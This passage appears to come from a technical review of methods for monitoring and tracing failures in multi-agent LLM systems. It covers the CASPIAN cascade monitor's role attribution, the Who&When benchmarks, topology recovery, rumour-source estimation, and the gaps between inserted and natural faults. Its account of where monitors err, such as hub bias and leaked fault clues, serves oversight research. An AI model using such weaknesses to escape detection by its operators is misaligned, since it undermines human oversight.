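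Alternatively, each alarm could trigger a second, different check. Suppose this check confirms 90% of real cascades and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. In the rarest case above, it would leave about 8 real cascades and 25 false alarms, so about one in four of the remaining alarms would be right. This assumes the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both look for unusual activity.

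### Origin, bridge and amplifier

When CASPIAN raises an alarm, it also names the agents that played three roles in the cascade. Venkatesh and colleagues compared its answers with labels taken from the attack instructions and the logs, in three frameworks and two sets of attacks:

| Role | Meaning | CASPIAN's rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The agent where the false claim or attack enters | Most outgoing influence when the warning signs begin | 73–86% |
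| Amplifier | The agent whose output the most later agents reuse | Highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence | 69–81% |
| Bridge | The first agent after the origin to carry the claim into another role, group or channel | Highest product of outgoing and incoming influence | 65–73% |

One agent can have several roles. If the search agent in the star introduces the false claim, the coordinator is both the bridge and the amplifier. Knowing the roles helps an operator choose a response. Correcting the search agent's claim removes the source, while blocking the coordinator's messages stops the spread even before anyone has found the source.

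Across six settings, CASPIAN reportedly named all three roles correctly in 33% to 51% of cascades. Each figure is within 0.1 percentage points of the product of the accuracies for the individual roles. This suggests the figures come from multiplying those accuracies, which is valid only if mistakes about the three roles are independent.

The rule for finding the origin favours hubs. If every link in a star is equally strong in both directions, the coordinator's outgoing total after the division in step 4 is four times any other agent's. CASPIAN would therefore identify the coordinator as the origin unless the real source's influence was unusually strong. The amplifier rule instead favours agents that receive little from others, because they get a high ratio even if few agents use their output.

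### Finding the decisive step in a log

Most research on tracing failures after they happen uses the Who&When benchmark, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed tasks. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the *decisive error*, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Logs from automatically generated teams have at most 10 steps, while those from Magentic-One, a team of five agents, have up to 130.

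Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error: reading the whole log at once, checking one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the error. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent responsible but was poor at finding the step where the error occurred. On average, the best methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

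Newer models and methods do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply prompted recent models. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) instead gave a model a map of how the steps depend on one another. In the results below, these two methods and GPT-4o worked without the task's correct answer.

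| Method | Step, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% | 29% | 12% |
| Best of the three GPT-4o methods | 17% | 9% | 51% | 53% |
| Opus 5, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs* with Opus 5 | 55% | 29% | 71% | 64% |
| BLADE | 54% | 31% | 67% | 59% |

The methods in the last three rows find the right step about equally often. Plain prompting names the right agent in long logs clearly more often than the other two, but the size of this lead is uncertain because, judging by their percentages, Zheng and colleagues tested only 28 long logs (and 63 short ones). The other two methods were tested on 58 long logs, so the gap between 29% and 31% is a single log. Stronger models than Opus 5 are already available, so plain prompting may now do better.

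Accuracy figures should also be compared with guesses that ignore the log's contents. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the first step is right for 16% of Who&When's short logs, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the long ones. The newest methods clearly beat both. But on three sets of failed customer-service tasks, no method tested beat always naming the last step, which was right 67% to 96% of the time because the agents had usually given up and the labels marked the step where they did.

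BLADE is designed to distinguish the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. In one log, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. A map of dependencies would link all these steps without showing which one was wrong. BLADE therefore selects the most likely links and checks whether each receiving step used its source faithfully. In four sets of logs, adding these checks to the map raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while the map alone had mixed effects. Checking all 1,228 logs in the study cost about $1.90.

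Investigators often don't need the exact step. *DeFA* (2026) reports that one step-by-step method found the exact step in 27% of Who&When logs and came within three steps in 61%. The second figure is less impressive for short logs, since three steps either way covers most of a ten-step log. For long logs, *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) uses conformal prediction to return a set of candidate steps that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This guarantee holds only if the calibration logs resemble the new ones.

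Combining verdicts can also be useful, even when many of them are wrong. In the long logs, all three original methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. An operator with dozens of failures can therefore learn which agent to improve first.

A model's poor answers may also understate what it can work out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 7B, a small model. The classifier found the decisive step in 48% of short logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. But the classifier learned from labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where in a log that step usually falls.

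### Recovering the topology from the log

Investigators may have a log but no record of how the team was organised. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recovers the team's topology, then uses it to diagnose the failure. A language model extracts links between agents and must cite the messages that support each one. The method uses these links to classify the team as a layered chain, a star, a decentralised group or a shared message pool.

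The method identified the topology correctly in 94% of 851 logs. But those logs came from three frameworks, each with only one topology, so clues about the framework could have revealed the topology. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues built all four topologies in a single framework, accuracy fell to 76% overall and 57% for shared message pools. A pool is probably harder to recognise because agents can read from it without addressing anyone.

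The diagnosis identifies the type of failure, such as ignored input or missing verification, but not the agent or step, so it can't be compared with the Who&When results. The score, from 0 to 1, averages the method's performance across 14 failure types. With the recovered topology, a cheap model's score rose from 0.17 to 0.35, close to the 0.37 that the stronger GPT-5.4 achieved from the log alone.

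Topology may not explain all of this improvement, because the model also received a description of each topology's typical failures and their past frequencies. Since each framework had only one topology, those frequencies may reflect the framework rather than the topology. In a separate set of logs with deliberately inserted faults, the cheap model's score rose only from 0.30 to 0.32.

Even so, the patterns suggest where an investigator should look first. Chains tended to lose information between agents, stars had more verification problems, and agents in shared pools drifted from the original instructions.

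### When nobody kept a log

Sometimes an investigator knows only who holds a claim now and who can communicate with whom. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, showed how to estimate the claim's source from such a snapshot. They assume that the claim has one source, that nobody forgets it, and that it takes a random time to cross each link, with the same average for every link.

For each possible source, their method counts the orders in which the rumour could have reached everyone who holds it. They call this count *rumour centrality*. Suppose five neighbouring agents in a long chain hold a claim, and messages can travel both ways. If it started with A, there is only one possible order, A, B, C, D, E. If it started with B, it could have reached A at any of four points. In a chain, every order is equally likely, so the counts give the probabilities directly:

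| Source | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible orders | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Probability | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |

The best guess is C, but it is probably wrong. In a chain of 101 holders, the middle agent would be the source only 8% of the time, and that probability approaches zero as the chain grows. In a network without loops where every participant has three links, the chance that the best guess is right approaches 25% as the number of holders grows. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (2011) notes that this limit never exceeds 50% in such networks, however many links each participant has. In simulations on larger networks, including maps of the internet and the US power grid, the method's guess was either the source or within a few links of it.

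Simple counting overestimates the probability that a hub is the source because it ignores differences in degree. In one of Shah and Zaman's examples, a hub and its four neighbours know the rumour, and each neighbour has one other contact who does not. Simple counting estimates that the hub is four times as likely to be the source as any one neighbour. It is actually twice as likely, so the probability that the hub is the source is only one third.

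*Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects* (2013) shows that a list of suspects can greatly improve the estimate of the source. If only A and B in the chain had web access, the claim would have started with B 80% of the time. A snapshot taken after everyone holds the claim doesn't help identify the source, because the claim would eventually reach everyone no matter who started it.

The method can also identify the wrong agent as the source. If agents at both ends of a chain read the same false web page, the method will place the source somewhere between them. A record of where each claim came from, such as Xie and colleagues' lineage graph, removes the need to estimate the source.

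### Injected and natural faults

Many of these methods seem to work better on faults that researchers inserted than on mistakes that agents made on their own. Researchers often use inserted faults because the cause is known and examples are easy to produce. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failures. Its creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept the runs that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent logs because methods already find nearly all the errors in them.

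Guo and colleagues made the clearest comparison by testing BLADE on both inserted faults and natural failures in Magentic-One. It found the right step in 81% of runs with an inserted fault but only 31% of natural failures. Part of the difference is explained by length, as the natural logs are much longer. BLADE's accuracy was 56% on runs with an inserted fault and more than seven agent steps.

The warning signs were also less informative in natural failures. A decision that BLADE flagged for misusing its source was the decisive error 60% of the time with inserted faults, but only 12% of the time in Who&When. An inserted fault interrupts work that was otherwise going well, whereas a naturally failing team may make several mistakes before the one that matters.

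Inserted faults can even leave direct clues. Magentic-One's coordinator keeps a record of its instructions, and in 636 of the 811 runs, the inserted error was the only event that didn't match this record. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing. A method with access to it might score highly by finding the mismatch, without being any good at tracing real failures.

The position of the error can also differ. In Who&When, decisive errors tend to come early, while *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* inserted its errors at random positions. A method calibrated on one of these patterns may therefore do worse on the other.

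All the cascades in CASPIAN's test came from deliberate attacks, so it's unclear how well the monitor detects an honest mistake that spreads. An operator should test any of these methods on the team's own past failures. With fifty labelled failures, the operator could measure an accuracy near 50% to within about 14 percentage points, enough to distinguish 31% from 81%.

### What counts as the cause

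Suppose the search agent misreads the supplier's page, the coordinator forwards the claim without checking it, and the writer puts it in the memo. Any of the three could have prevented the failure. The search agent is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its mistake came first. Naagarajan and Streif instead look for the step after which success is no longer possible, which might be the person's decision to drop the supplier.

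Failed agent runs often contain no single step that put the goal out of reach. Such a step occurred in only 66 of 596 failed customer-service runs (11%). In the others, the agent stopped although it could still have completed the task. The share of failed runs with such a step ranged from 0% to 87% across agents and benchmarks, so a method that always picks one decisive step will often pick one that didn't put the goal out of reach.

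Several mistakes can also cause a failure together. If the search agent and the analyst agent both misread the page, correcting only one mistake might leave the memo wrong, in which case neither would count as decisive. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) raises this objection to single-step corrections and looks for a set of steps instead.

Experts disagree about causes even when they have the full log. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators labelled failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats such disagreement as information about the failure and keeps the different answers. This seems sensible when several agents missed a chance to stop an error, because forcing the experts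 to agree on one agent would hide the others.

The agent that introduced an error is not always the best one to change. Suppose a search agent misreads a source for 4% of memos, and a coordinator and then a writer each catch half of the mistakes that reach them. Then 1% of finished memos are wrong. Halving the search agent's error rate would reduce this to 0.5%, but raising the coordinator's catch rate to 90% would reduce it to 0.2%. An operator can compare such fixes by replaying failed runs with each one in place, without first deciding which agent was to blame.
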